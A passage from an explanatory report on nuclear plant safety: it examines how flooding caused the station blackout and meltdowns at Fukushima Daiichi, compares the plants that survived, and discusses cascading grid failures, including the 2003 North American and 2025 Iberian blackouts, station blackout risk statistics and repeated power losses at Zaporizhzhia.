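| Seawater pumps | On the shore, about 4 metres above sea level | All six units lost them |
| Diesel generators and their switchgear | Mostly on the ground and basement floors | One generator out of 13 could still supply power |
| Batteries at Units 1, 2 and 4 | Lower floors | Power faded within 10 to 15 minutes |
| Batteries at Unit 3 | Slightly higher in the building | Power lasted about two days |

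Units 1 to 5 were now in station blackout. The plant's designers had planned for a blackout of up to eight hours but assumed the batteries would work. At Units 1, 2 and 4 the operators also lost their instruments and controls, and they had no procedure for that.

### Why dry generators were useless

Each unit had two emergency diesel generators, and Unit 6 had a third. Ten of the 13 needed seawater to cool their engines. The other three, one each at Units 2, 4 and 6, used air.

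Losing the seawater pumps was enough to stop the ten water-cooled generators, whether or not water reached them. At least one generator, at Unit 6, was in good condition and ran again on 19 March after workers restored power to its cooling system.

The air-cooled generators at Units 2 and 4, on the ground floor of a building that stored used fuel, did not need the pumps and appear to have stayed dry. But their switchgear, the switchboards and panels that carry current from a generator to equipment, was in the basement of the same building and flooded. Some low-voltage switchboards at the two units also escaped the water, but they did not help because the flood had reached the high-voltage boards that fed them, according to *The Development of and Lessons from the Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Accident* (2013) by the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which owned and ran the plant.

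Only the air-cooled generator at Unit 6 kept running. It was in a separate building on higher ground.

Fukushima Daiichi had 13 emergency generators, ten cooled by water and three by air. This difference offered protection only against a smaller flood. A wave somewhat below 10 metres would probably have destroyed the seawater pumps and stopped the water-cooled generators, leaving the air-cooled ones to supply Units 2, 4 and 6. Cables between neighbouring units could then have carried some of that power to Units 1, 3 and 5. The actual tsunami rose above the 10-metre ground and also reached the switchgear and batteries, removing most of the remaining protection within minutes. Poulat (2013), in *Successive evolutions of the Defence in depth concept*, calls this kind of sudden change a "cliff edge effect" and recommends safety margins to avoid it.

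An alpha factor for diesel generators could not have revealed the problem with the switchgear in the basement, because the switchgear lies outside the component boundary. To find it, an analyst would have had to trace each generator's connections through the building and ask how high the water might rise. The IAEA found that the plant's risk assessments did not cover flooding inside the buildings.

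### From lost power to melted fuel

Units 1, 2 and 3, which had been running, each had a cooling system that could work without alternating current. Unit 1 had an isolation condenser, in which steam from the reactor passes through tubes in a tank of cold water, condenses and flows back by gravity. Units 2 and 3 had pumps that ran on steam from their reactors. All these systems used batteries for their controls.

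If the cooling systems stopped, operators could use fire engines or a diesel fire pump. These could push water into Unit 1 only if the reactor pressure fell from its normal level of about 70 bar to below about 8 bar. To lower the pressure, operators had to open relief valves, which needed battery power and compressed gas. Losing the batteries could therefore disable the cooling systems and also keep the pumps from replacing them.

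The table gives approximate times after the tsunami, mainly from the IAEA's analysis.

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling stopped | Just before the flood | 68 hours | 35 hours |
| Severe fuel damage began | 4 to 5 hours | 76 hours | 43 hours |
| Hydrogen exploded in the building | 24 hours | No explosion | 67 hours |

At Unit 1, the operators had been turning the isolation condenser on and off and had just turned it off when the tsunami hit. Without working indicators, they could not tell which valves were open. At 6:18 pm a few lamps came back on and showed that some valves were closed. The operators opened them, but the condenser still did not work. Other valves, inside the containment, had probably closed automatically when their control circuits lost power. These valves are designed to seal the containment, so the safety feature that isolates the containment probably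 disabled the one that cools the reactor.

The relief valves would not open either. The pressure in Unit 1 fell only in the early hours of 12 March, most likely because molten fuel had broken through the bottom of the reactor vessel. A fire engine began pumping water into the reactor at 4:00 am, about 12 hours after the tsunami and long after the fuel had started to melt.

Unit 2 lost its batteries too, but its steam-driven pump happened to be running when the flood hit. The pump ran for about 68 hours with nobody controlling it, although its designers had intended it to run for at least four. Units 1 and 2 suffered much the same loss of power, and they fared differently in large part because cooling was on in Unit 2 and off in Unit 1 at that moment.

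Unit 3 still had battery power, so its operators could read their instruments and control two steam-driven pumps. They switched off less important equipment to save the batteries. The first pump stopped after about 20 hours, and the second, larger one started automatically. At 2:42 am on 13 March, the operators shut down the larger pump because it was running outside its normal range and they feared it would break and leak radioactive steam.

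The operators expected to switch to the diesel fire pump without interrupting the cooling. But the relief valves did not open, the pressure rose too high for the fire pump to overcome, and they could not restart the larger pump. Workers collected batteries from cars to power the valves. Water did not reach the reactor until 9:25 am, nearly seven hours after the operators had stopped the larger pump.

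In all three reactors, the metal tubes around the fuel overheated and reacted with steam, producing large amounts of hydrogen. The containment vessels held nitrogen instead of air, which kept the hydrogen from burning inside them. But as heat and pressure damaged the vessels, hydrogen leaked into the surrounding buildings, which contained enough air for it to burn.

### How trouble spread between reactors

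The tsunami made the site difficult to cross. It carried away manhole covers, leaving open holes, and moved a heavy oil tank onto the road north of Unit 1, according to *Insights Concerning the Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Accident*. Aftershocks and tsunami warnings repeatedly stopped work.

The lack of instruments also made it hard to decide which reactor needed help first. On the first evening, staff did not know whether Unit 2's pump was running and assumed it had stopped. At 9:01 pm they told the authorities that Unit 2's fuel would be uncovered by about 9:40. But Unit 2 was still being cooled, and Unit 1's fuel was melting. Staff could not confirm that Unit 2's pump was working until about 3:00 the next morning, after a team reached the equipment on foot.

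Radiation from the damaged fuel then slowed the repairs. At about midnight, the site superintendent ordered preparations to vent Unit 1, which meant releasing gas from the containment before the pressure burst it. The preparations took about 14 hours because workers had to operate some valves by hand in areas with high radiation and lacked compressed air for others.

During the same hours, other workers connected a mobile power supply to Units 1 and 2. It began powering Unit 1 at 3:30 pm on 12 March. Six minutes later, hydrogen exploded in the Unit 1 building. The blast wrecked the new cables, damaged the hoses laid for seawater and scattered radioactive rubble. TEPCO reports that the explosion also damaged power lines that crews were preparing for Unit 3. Seawater injection at Unit 1 began at 7:04 pm, after the reactor had received no water for about four hours.

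Units 1 and 3 also shared an improvised water supply. Fire engines pumped seawater to both from a pit beside Unit 3, where the tsunami had left a pool. By 1:10 am on 14 March the pit was nearly empty, so staff kept the remaining water for Unit 3 and stopped supplying Unit 1. They were still refilling the pit when hydrogen exploded at Unit 3 at 11:01 am, destroying nearby hoses and fire engines. These interruptions left Unit 3 without water for five hours and Unit 1 for 18.

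Crews had prepared fire engines and a venting route at Unit 2 in case its pump failed. The explosion at Unit 3 damaged the fire engines and closed a valve on the venting route, and nobody could reopen the valve. The pump failed at about the same time. The fuel began to melt that evening, and the containment failed early on 15 March. TEPCO believes that Unit 2 released more radioactive material than either Unit 1 or Unit 3.

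Unit 2 might not have survived even without the explosion next door. Staff tried to inject seawater at 1:05 pm, two hours after the blast, but the reactor's pressure was too high, and opening the relief valves took hours. The explosion deprived the operators of equipment they badly needed, but they would have faced the pressure problem anyway.

The explosion at Unit 1 had one helpful effect on Unit 2, where it knocked open a panel high in the building's wall. Hydrogen probably escaped through the opening, which would explain why the Unit 2 building did not explode.

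The last explosion, at 6:14 am on 15 March, was in the Unit 4 building. Unit 4 had no fuel in its reactor, so staff feared that the water in its storage pool had boiled away and that the fuel there was producing hydrogen. The pool held more than 1,300 fuel assemblies, and the building's walls were no longer intact. A helicopter crew saw water in the pool the next day, and later inspections showed that the level had never fallen to the fuel.

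The hydrogen had come from Unit 3. Units 3 and 4 shared an exhaust chimney, and their exhaust pipes joined before reaching it. When operators vented Unit 3, some of the gas flowed backwards through Unit 4's ventilation filters and ducts into its building. Sharing a chimney avoided the need to build a second one, but it also allowed an accident at one reactor to spread to the other unit.

The plant's accident guidelines did not cover several reactors losing power at once. If only one reactor had been damaged, staff could have used equipment, water and people from the other five. In March 2011, several reactors needed these resources at the same time. Sharing electricity also depended on a neighbouring unit still having power. Cables linked Units 1 and 2, Units 3 and 4, and Units 5 and 6, so the first two pairs had no power to share once both units in each pair had lost their own.

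NAIIC concluded that nobody could have changed the course of events once the plant had lost both alternating current and batteries, given the poor training and preparation. The IAEA found that operators could still have cooled the reactors with improvised equipment if they had had reliable instruments and a simple way to lower the pressure. These findings are compatible, because Units 1 and 2 had neither when operators needed them.

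### The reactors that survived

Three other groups of reactors went through the same earthquake without melting. They are useful comparisons for Units 1 to 3, but they differed from those units in more than one way.

The air-cooled generator at Units 5 and 6 supplied Unit 6 throughout, and workers connected it to Unit 5 about 16 hours after the blackout began. A temporary underwater pump later replaced the lost seawater pumps, and both reactors reached a stable, cool state on 20 March.

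The generator clearly mattered, but it also helped that both reactors had been shut down well before the earthquake and were producing much less heat. Water did not begin flowing into Unit 5 until 62 hours after the tsunami. Unit 3, which had the same electrical output and also kept its batteries at first, lost its cooling after 35 hours. If Unit 5 had been running when the earthquake struck, the same generator might not have saved it.

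Fukushima Daini, another TEPCO plant about 12 kilometres to the south, is a better comparison because all four of its reactors were running. The tsunami there was lower, and the main buildings stood 12 metres above sea level. Even so, water disabled nine of the 12 diesel generators and the seawater pumps at three of the four reactors. Units 1 and 2 had no working generator.

Fukushima Daini still had one of its four grid lines, which kept instruments and some pumps working, so the operators could monitor the reactors and keep water in them. Over the next few days, workers replaced flooded pump motors and laid temporary cables. All four reactors reached cold shutdown before operators had to vent them.

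Daini therefore shows that a plant can lose its normal route for removing heat and still recover, if it has some power and a few days to make repairs. It does not show that grid lines are a dependable defence, because after the earthquake Daini had only one usable line and Daiichi had none, and a little more damage might have cut Daini's last line too. The flood at Daini was also lower and left more switchgear intact, so the grid line was not the only reason it fared better than Daiichi.

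Onagawa, owned by a different company, Tohoku Electric, was the nuclear plant closest to the earthquake. Its site was about 14.8 metres above sea level. The earthquake lowered the land by about a metre, and the tsunami reached about 13 metres, so the main site stayed above the water. All three reactors shut down safely.

Tohoku Electric had expected a tsunami of only about 3 metres, close to the first estimate for Fukushima Daiichi, but still chose the higher site. At Daiichi, the natural ground was about 35 metres above sea level, and the builders dug much of it away before building the reactors. Unlike a spare generator, elevation protects the pumps, switchgear and batteries at the same time.

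But Onagawa's margin was less than a metre by the time the wave arrived, and the wave that hit Daiichi would have overtopped the Onagawa site. Despite the site's elevation, seawater came up through an opening connected to the intake and flooded part of the cooling equipment for Onagawa's Unit 2, which stopped two of that reactor's three emergency generators. Onagawa also kept a grid line, so its good outcome does not isolate the effect of elevation, just as Daini's does not isolate the effect of outside power.

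Of the running reactors, every one that lost all alternating current melted, and none of the others did. This pattern comes from one earthquake and three sites, so it cannot be used to estimate how much risk a higher site, an extra grid line or another air-cooled generator would remove elsewhere.

### Why the flood estimate was too low

The designers based their first estimate of tsunami height on a single event, the 1960 tsunami from an earthquake in Chile, which measured 3.1 metres at a port in Fukushima Prefecture. They adopted that height because they had no record of a large tsunami from the sea floor directly offshore.

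| Estimate or event | Height | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Original design, 1960s | 3.1 metres | The 1960 tsunami from Chile |
| TEPCO's estimate in 2009 | 6.1 metres | An engineering society's method, with new data on the seabed and tides |
| TEPCO's trial calculation, 2007–2009 | About 15 metres | A magnitude 8.3 earthquake off Fukushima |
| Tsunami of 11 March 2011 | 14 to 15 metres | Measured on site |

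The 6.1-metre estimate used a method that the Japan Society of Civil Engineers published in 2002. The method relied on historical earthquakes and assumed that no earthquake would cause a tsunami along the part of the Japan Trench off Fukushima. Records covering a few centuries are too short to justify that assumption. If large earthquakes struck a stretch of coast once every 1,000 years on average, 400 years of records would have about a two-in-three chance of containing none.

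Also in 2002, a government research body, the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion, proposed a different model that allowed for earthquakes off Fukushima. TEPCO used this model for the trial calculation, which showed a flood covering the site. The company then asked the engineering society to review the models, and that review was still under way in March 2011.

TEPCO responded to the lower estimate, made in 2009, by raising the motors of some seawater pumps. It did nothing to keep water away from the diesel generators, and the regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, did not require it to. Yet the IAEA points out that flooding had already reached two reactors at Blayais in France in 1999 and seawater pumps at Madras in India in 2004.

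In its 2012 investigation, TEPCO stressed that neither it nor the government's researchers had expected several sections of the fault to break together and produce a magnitude 9 earthquake. That is true, but it is a weak defence of the flood protection, because TEPCO did not need to foresee such an earthquake to know that the switchgear might flood. The trial calculation had reached nearly the same water level with a magnitude 8.3 earthquake, which releases roughly a tenth as much energy.

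TEPCO could reasonably have doubted the 15-metre tsunami estimate, since experts disagreed, and a large seawall is expensive. But while the review continued, it could have sealed doors, moved some batteries and switchgear upstairs, or kept mobile generators on the high ground behind the plant. None of these measures would have guaranteed success, but they would have addressed the power supply's vulnerability to flooding, which caused most of the damage.

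### Where the two inquiries differ

The IAEA and NAIIC agree that the original estimate relied too heavily on historical records. They also agree that TEPCO had a much higher estimate before the accident and that neither the company nor the regulator acted on it in time, but they give different reasons for this inaction.

The IAEA emphasises the role of a shared belief that Japanese plants were already safe, which discouraged people from questioning the design. Regulation did not compensate for this. Japan did not require regular reassessment of natural hazards, its guidance on tsunamis was brief, and it was unclear which of several agencies could order a prompt change.

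NAIIC is much harsher, calling the accident "manmade" and blaming collusion between the government, the regulator and TEPCO. It says that TEPCO and the regulator had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the site could cut off all power, and that TEPCO resisted new rules because they might interrupt operations or weaken its position in lawsuits. It also finds that power companies were improperly involved in choosing the engineering society's method, which the regulator accepted without checking.

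Two of TEPCO's arguments about the tsunami risk favoured waiting. According to NAIIC, the company used a probability calculation, which the inquiry considered biased, to argue that a large tsunami was unlikely, but it also argued that probability methods were too uncertain to base safety decisions on.

NAIIC could demand documents and interviewed more than 1,100 people, so its evidence about the dealings between TEPCO and the regulator deserves weight. Its chairman's claim that the fundamental causes lay in Japanese culture is less convincing. Tohoku Electric worked in the same culture and built Onagawa on higher ground, and Babcock & Wilcox ignored a specific warning despite working in a very different culture. The IAEA's account is more cautious, but it does not explain why a company that had calculated a 15-metre flood continued to believe its plant was safe. The incentives that NAIIC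 describes help to explain that belief.

Courts have also disagreed about how much TEPCO's managers should have foreseen. In 2022 a Tokyo court ordered four former executives to pay the company about 13 trillion yen in damages. An appeal court overturned the order in June 2025, finding that the executives could not have foreseen the tsunami. That ruling concerned personal liability, and evidence too weak to establish liability can still give a safety engineer good reason to move a switchboard.

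Weightman (2013), who led an IAEA mission to Japan after the accident, argues in *Fukushima* that a "common mode failure" among institutions defeated the technical protections. TEPCO's own staff, the rest of the industry, the regulator and international reviewers could in principle all have challenged the flood estimate, but none did so effectively. Weightman uses the engineering term as an analogy and does not try to measure how dependent the reviewers were, but NAIIC's findings support his account. If the regulator accepted a method that the power companies had helped to choose, its approval added little to their own judgement.

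The two inquiries also disagree about whether the earthquake damaged Unit 1 before the water came. The IAEA found no indication that the shaking had damaged the main safety features of any reactor. NAIIC thought a small coolant leak was possible. Workers had seen water on the fourth floor of the building, and several people involved in stopping the isolation condenser said they did this to check for a leak, because the pressure was falling fast. TEPCO said the operators were limiting the rate of cooling, as their procedures required. NAIIC also noted that TEPCO took its tsunami arrival times from a gauge 1.5 kilometres offshore, so one of Unit 1's emergency power supplies might have failed before the water reached it.

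Japan's new regulator, the Nuclear Regulation Authority, concluded in 2014 that the tsunami had cut the power and that the water on the fourth floor had probably come from the fuel pool above. Nobody can yet inspect all the pipes inside the containment, so a small leak caused by the earthquake remains possible. However, losing the isolation condenser was enough to melt the fuel within hours, even without a leak. The question still matters for other plants because, if the earthquake did break a pipe, raising the switchgear and batteries above the water would not have been enough to protect Unit 1.

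## Cascading failures in power grids and their effect on nuclear plants

At Fukushima, the earthquake damaged the power lines and substations that fed the plant. A plant can also lose outside power because of a fault hundreds of kilometres away, since each failure in a grid puts more strain on the remaining equipment. The disturbance often shuts down the reactor too, so the plant loses grid power and its own generation almost simultaneously.

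### How a grid failure spreads

Electricity flows along every available path between generators and customers. When one line disconnects, its load shifts almost instantly to the others. Suppose three identical lines each carry 300 megawatts into a city and can safely carry 500. If one line fails, the other two carry 450 megawatts each. If a second fails, the last one must carry 900 and will soon fail too.

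Grid operators run the grid so that losing any single line or generator will not overload the rest, a rule much like the single-failure criterion for reactors. After a loss, they adjust the power flows so that the grid can withstand another. A cascade can begin when a second failure comes before they have made this adjustment, or when they do not know about the first.

An overloaded line heats up, stretches and sags, and may touch a tree and short-circuit. Protective relays, which measure current and voltage, then open circuit breakers to disconnect it. A relay may also disconnect a line that has no fault, because a heavy current at low voltage looks much like a distant short circuit. Disconnecting the line protects it from damage but shifts its load to other lines.

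When one power line fails, the next to fail may be far away. In a 1996 blackout in the western United States, hundreds of miles separated many successive failures (Korkali, Veneman and colleagues, 2017, *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependence*).

If enough lines disconnect, the grid splits into islands. In an island with too little generation, the generators slow down and the frequency of the alternating current falls below its normal 50 or 60 cycles per second. Automatic equipment then cuts off some customers to restore the balance, a process called load shedding. If the frequency keeps falling, generators disconnect to avoid damage, and the shortage gets worse.

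Voltage can also move outside its limits. It depends largely on reactive power, energy that flows back and forth between equipment and the grid without doing useful work. Heavily loaded lines absorb reactive power and lower the voltage, while lightly loaded lines produce it and raise the voltage. Generators and other equipment have to correct the difference locally because reactive power does not travel far, but they disconnect if the voltage gets too high or too low.

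### The branching-process model

The simplest mathematical model of a cascade leaves out all this physics. Each failure causes a random number of further failures, with an average of λ (lambda). One initial failure causes λ failures on average in the next generation, λ² in the one after that, and so on. If λ is below 1, the expected total from n initial failures is

n × (1 + λ + λ² + …) = n / (1 − λ).

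One failure leads to an average total of two, including itself, when λ = 0.5, and ten when λ = 0.9. Starting with three failures triples these totals to six and 30. A grid close to the limit is very sensitive to small changes, since raising λ from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the average total.

Cascades differ widely from one another, which the average doesn't show. The table is based on the assumption that the number of further failures follows a Poisson distribution, the usual choice for counting independent random events.

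| λ | Average total from one failure | Cascades that stop at the first failure | Chance of at least 100 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 61% | Less than 1 in 10 billion |
| 0.9 | 10 | 41% | About 1 in 60 |

Even at 0.9, the most common outcome is no further failures, so an operator could see many harmless line failures on a grid that was close to a large blackout.

In *Exploring cascading outages and weather via processing historic data* (2017), Ian Dobson and colleagues measured an average λ of 0.28 from a utility's records, which makes the expected total number of outages about 1.4 times the initial number. Cascading roughly doubled the probability of losing more than one line and made losing more than five about ten times as likely. About 0.7% of the events involved ten or more lines.

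A single λ describes years of records better than it predicts what a grid will do on a given day. *Cascading Power Outages Propagate Locally in an Influence Graph* (2015) notes that losing a large, heavily loaded line tends to cause more failures than losing a small one. λ can also rise during a cascade, because each loss leaves less spare capacity. *Estimating the Propagation of Interdependent Cascading Outages with Multi-Type Branching Processes* (2014) extends the model to several types of failure that can cause one another, but still does not represent the flow of power.

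### Interdependent networks

A grid also depends on communications equipment, which in turn needs electricity. In *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (2009, published in *Nature* in 2010), Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues modelled this as two networks in which every power station needs one particular computer and every computer needs one particular power station.

The model starts by removing some power stations at random, along with the computers that depend on them. Any station cut off from the main group of stations stops working, and so does its computer. Losing those computers cuts off others from the main group of computers, and these fail along with their stations. This repeats until every remaining station and computer belongs to the main group in its own network.

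For randomly connected networks with an average of k links per node, a single network keeps a large working group as long as more than 1/k of its nodes survive the initial failure. Two interdependent networks need more than 2.4554/k. With four links per node, a single network can therefore lose up to 75% of its nodes and still keep a large working group, but the pair can lose only about 39%. When the pair's initial losses pass that limit, the share of nodes still working at the end of the cascade drops abruptly from about 31% to almost zero.

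A few highly connected hubs usually make a single network better at surviving random failures. In the model, however, hubs make a pair of interdependent networks more vulnerable than a pair whose links are spread evenly, because a hub in one network may rely on a poorly connected node in the other.

The main objection is that real grids do not fail this way. In *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?*, Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010) compared simulated blackout sizes with measures based only on a grid's connections, and concluded that such measures can be misleading. A power station also does not normally stop because its communications fail. Operators can no longer monitor or control it remotely, but it can keep running on local controls, and most grid communications equipment has backup batteries.

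Korkali and colleagues used a model of the Polish grid, which has 2,383 nodes, to test how links to a communications network affect cascading failures. In their most pessimistic version, a communications failure immediately disconnected the generators and customers at the same location, and adding communications links made the grid more fragile. In two more realistic versions, adding links made the grid sturdier, because the control centre could reduce generation or demand before overloads spread. They also note that communications failures reportedly slowed the recovery from Italy's 2003 blackout, which is different from making the blackout spread.

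These objections make the 39% figure unsuitable for judging a real grid. But the simulated control centre chose the best available response whenever its links worked. In August 2003, North American operators had power and working links but did not know that their grid was failing.

### North America, 14 August 2003

The blackout began in northern Ohio, on the network of the utility FirstEnergy. It spread to eight US states and Ontario and cut power to about 50 million people. The timeline below follows the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004).

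| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:14 pm | FirstEnergy's alarm software stops working. |
| 2:41 pm | The main server running the software fails. |
| 2:54 pm | The backup server fails. |
| 3:05 to 3:41 pm | Three 345-kilovolt lines touch trees and disconnect. |
| From 3:39 pm | Smaller lines begin to overload. Sixteen eventually fail. |
| 4:06 pm | Another 345-kilovolt line, Sammis–Star, disconnects. |
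| 4:10 to 4:13 pm | The cascade spreads across the north-eastern United States and Ontario. |

FirstEnergy's backup server did not protect against the software fault because it ran the same software as the main server. When the main server failed, the backup took over all its programs, including the stalled alarm program, and failed 13 minutes later.

The operators did not realise the alarms had stopped, so they took the lack of warnings to mean the grid was healthy. They discounted phone calls from neighbouring companies and plants reporting trouble. The regional organisation that oversaw FirstEnergy could not correct them in time because its own analysis software was not working properly for most of the afternoon.

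The first line to touch a tree was carrying only 44% of its rated load, so the immediate cause was poor tree-trimming. The next two lines to do so were at 88% and 93%, because they had taken on load from the lines already lost. The Sammis–Star line then disconnected without touching anything, because its relay measured high current and low voltage and responded as if there were a short circuit.

For about an hour before Sammis–Star failed, the failures were slow enough for operators to intervene. The task force found that cutting off 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before then could have prevented the wider blackout, which interrupted about 61,800 megawatts. After Sammis–Star disconnected, the cascade soon became too fast for operators to stop, so a constant λ fits this sequence poorly.

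NERC, the industry's reliability council, rejected explanations limited to equipment. Its *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) attributes the blackout to decisions and failures to act by people and organisations, and says that blaming a tree "serves no useful purpose". This is a sensible way to assign responsibility, because someone should have trimmed the trees. But engineers also need to know that the alarm software could stop without alerting anyone and that the fault would carry over to the backup server.

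Nine US and seven Canadian reactors shut down quickly as the grid's voltage and frequency became unstable. The task force found no evidence that the nuclear plants had started the blackout or inappropriately contributed to its spread. Four more Canadian reactors disconnected from the grid but kept running at reduced power to supply their own equipment, so they were available to help restart the grid. Most US reactors are not set up to do this, so they depended on diesel generators.

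### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

In the Iberian blackout, rising voltage cascaded through the grid. *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring* (ECO News, 2026) reports that the official panel working for ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, called it the most severe European blackout in over 20 years and the first anywhere to result from overvoltage.

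Late that morning, power flows between Spain and the rest of Europe began to oscillate. Operators damped the oscillations partly by reducing exports to France and bringing more lines into service. Both steps reduced the load on the lines, which then produced more reactive power and raised the voltage.

Spain had limited means of lowering the voltage. Rules fixed the reactive power of many wind and solar plants in proportion to their output, so these plants did not adjust it in response to the voltage. When their output fell, they absorbed less reactive power, which pushed the voltage up. Some conventional power stations that were supposed to control the voltage absorbed less reactive power than expected. Operators had to switch some voltage-lowering equipment by hand, which took too long once the voltage began to climb quickly.

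Shortly before 12:33 pm, a transformer near Granada disconnected, cutting off about 355 megawatts of generation. Solar plants near Badajoz disconnected about 20 seconds later, followed by plants in several other provinces. Each loss removed equipment that had been absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and more plants disconnected. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* reports that at 12:33:19 the frequency was falling and the peninsula was losing step with the rest of Europe, and that two seconds later all its alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had disconnected.

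Load shedding, the main automatic defence against falling frequency, started in both countries but could not save the grid. It disconnects customers to compensate for a shortage of generation, which had developed by then. But disconnecting customers also reduces the load on the lines, which raises the voltage, so load shedding aggravated the overvoltage that was disconnecting the generators.

Spain lost its entire national load of 25,638 megawatts, and Portugal lost all 5,900 megawatts of its own, according to Digital Substation. The cascade took about 90 seconds. Restoring the grid took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain.

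Critics of Spain's energy policy blamed the blackout on the country's heavy use of renewables and its plan to close its nuclear plants. The government rejected this (Maturana and Blackburn, 2026). ENTSO-E (2026) attributes the blackout to a combination of factors, including oscillations, gaps in voltage control and rapid disconnections of generators. Additional large conventional or nuclear generators would probably have helped if they had controlled the voltage properly. But solar and wind plants can also control voltage if they have suitable equipment and the rules require it, so the case for changing the rules is stronger than the case against renewables themselves.

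Four of Spain's seven reactors were running, and all four shut down automatically. Diesel generators powered the Spanish plants' safety equipment until the grid returned, and Spain's nuclear regulator reported no safety problem. A French reactor at Golfech, not far from the Spanish border, also shut down. The Spanish reactors took days to return to service, so they contributed little to restoring the grid. Grid operators relied heavily on hydroelectric plants and the links to France and Morocco instead.

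### Losing the reactor and the grid together

A running reactor normally shuts down when it loses the grid, because its turbine suddenly has nowhere to send its power and the main coolant pumps may lose their supply. A reactor that shuts down for reasons unrelated to the grid can also disturb the grid, which suddenly loses perhaps 1,000 megawatts. If the grid is already strained, the voltage at the plant may then fall too low to run its safety equipment. US design criteria therefore require measures to reduce the chance that losing the reactor's own generation also cuts off its outside power.

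Treating reactor shutdowns and grid losses as independent would greatly underestimate how often they occur together. Suppose a reactor shuts down unexpectedly once every two years and loses the grid for six hours once every 28 years. If the timing were unrelated, a shutdown would fall within one of these outages about once in 80,000 years. If losing the grid causes the reactor to shut down, the two occur together once every 28 years.

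The 28-year figure is an estimate from *Reevaluation of Station Blackout Risk at Nuclear Power Plants* (Eide, Gentillon and colleagues, 2005), which studied losses of outside power that came with a reactor shutdown. US plants had 24 such losses from 1997 to 2004, in about 724 combined years of reactor operation.

| Where the loss began | Number of losses | Estimated frequency per reactor |
|---|---|---|
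| Inside the plant | 1 | Once in 480 years |
| The plant's switchyard | 7 | Once in 97 years |
| The wider grid | 13 | Once in 54 years |
| Severe weather | 3 | Once in 207 years |
| All causes | 24 | Once in 28 years |

The estimates are slightly higher than those calculated from the raw counts because the method adds half an event to each category so that categories with no losses do not get a frequency of zero.

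Eight of the 13 grid losses happened on the same afternoon, 14 August 2003. Without them, the same method would give a grid loss about once in 130 years instead of once in 54. Idaho National Laboratory has since updated the series, including in Johnson and Ma (2024), *Analysis of Loss-of-Offsite-Power Events 2023 Update*. The laboratory's *Analysis of Loss-of-Offsite-Power Events* covering events up to 2020 bases most of its calculations on 2006 to 2020, so those calculations exclude the 2003 blackout. Using recent data makes sense when grids and rules have changed, but large blackouts are rare enough that 15 years may easily contain none.

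The duration of a power loss matters as much as its frequency, because backup generators must keep running until the grid returns. The NRC found that in 2003 power took between one and six and a half hours to return to the affected plants' switchyards. Severe weather can do more lasting damage. In 1992, Hurricane Andrew cut Turkey Point in Florida off from the grid for more than five days.

Idaho National Laboratory's *Analysis of Loss-of-Offsite-Power Events 1987-2018* finds clear seasonal patterns in losses of offsite power caused by the grid and by weather. Servicing a diesel generator is therefore riskier in some months than in others.

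A wide blackout can make several nuclear plants depend on emergency power at once. The failure probabilities that Ma calculated for US plants imply a roughly 0.2% to 0.7% chance that at least one of eight emergency power systems would fail at the start, even if failures at different plants are independent. During the 2003 blackout, diesel generators kept all the affected reactors in a safe condition.

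### Zaporizhzhia

Eide and colleagues' estimates assume peacetime conditions, in which crews can repair the grid. At the Zaporizhzhia plant in southern Ukraine, which Russia has occupied since March 2022, fighting has repeatedly damaged power lines and prevented repairs. The plant has six reactors and is one of the largest in Europe. Before the war, it had ten outside power lines, four at 750 kilovolts and six at 330, according to the IAEA's *Update 343*.

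By late November 2026, the plant had lost all outside power 28 times since the invasion. The losses have become much more frequent. The 12th came on 13 December 2025, almost four years into the war, and the next 16 came in less than a year.

In December 2025, the plant lost its last two power lines at the same time. The lines ran at different voltages and one served as a backup to the other, but the IAEA's *Update 333* attributes the loss to widespread military activity that disrupted the country's grid. The main line, Dniprovska, has been out of service since 24 March 2026. Only the 330-kilovolt Ferosplavna-1 line remains, so losing it would disconnect the plant from the grid.

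The plant can lose power even when an attack does not hit this line directly. Xinhua's *IAEA warns of fragile nuclear safety after latest power loss* (2026) reports that on 3 July 2026, military activity triggered protective equipment on connected lines and the plant lost power again. Cascades have affected other Ukrainian sites too. In early 2026, the loss of lines to neighbouring countries set off further disconnections inside Ukraine, according to the IAEA's *Update 339* (2026). One reactor shut down automatically, reactors at other plants reduced power, and Chernobyl lost all outside power for about an hour.

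Some losses at Zaporizhzhia have been brief. One in April 2026 lasted about 60 minutes. Others have lasted far longer than the blackouts in North America or Spain:

- about 30 days from 23 September 2025
- 18 days from 20 August 2026
- ten days from 25 November 2026

During the August outage, the plant's diesel reserves ran down. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said afterwards that the plant had faced "a possible station blackout", according to World Nuclear News' *Zaporizhzhia reconnected to external power after 18 days* (2026).

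The Zaporizhzhia plant has 19 emergency diesel generators, but a long power outage drains their fuel, and it drains faster when more of them run. In November 2026, four started automatically, and staff later switched off two to save fuel. World Nuclear News' *IAEA seeks fresh local ceasefire for Zaporizhzhia power line repairs* (2026) reports that the plant also suspended heating on the site and stopped all the pumps that remove heat from the reactors, planning to restart them from time to time. The IAEA estimated that the remaining fuel would run two generators for more than ten days.

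Staff were able to stop the pumps because all six reactors are in cold shutdown and their fuel now produces little decay heat. After the September repair, the whole station was using only 11 megawatts. If all power failed, staff would have much more time to respond than the operators at Fukushima had. Even so, UN News (2025) reports that the fuel could melt if nobody restored power in time, and that the plant keeps mobile diesel generators for this reason.

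Repairing the lines has required agreement between the two armies. The IAEA arranged a ninth local ceasefire, which began at 6:00 am on 5 December 2026. Engineers reconnected Ferosplavna-1 at 5:46 pm that day, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Zaporizhzhya nuclear power plant reconnects to Ukraine's power grid* (2026), and the plant's Russian-controlled management confirmed that the grid was again meeting its power needs. Dniprovska remained out of service, so the plant still depended on one line.

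## Diversity in equipment and software

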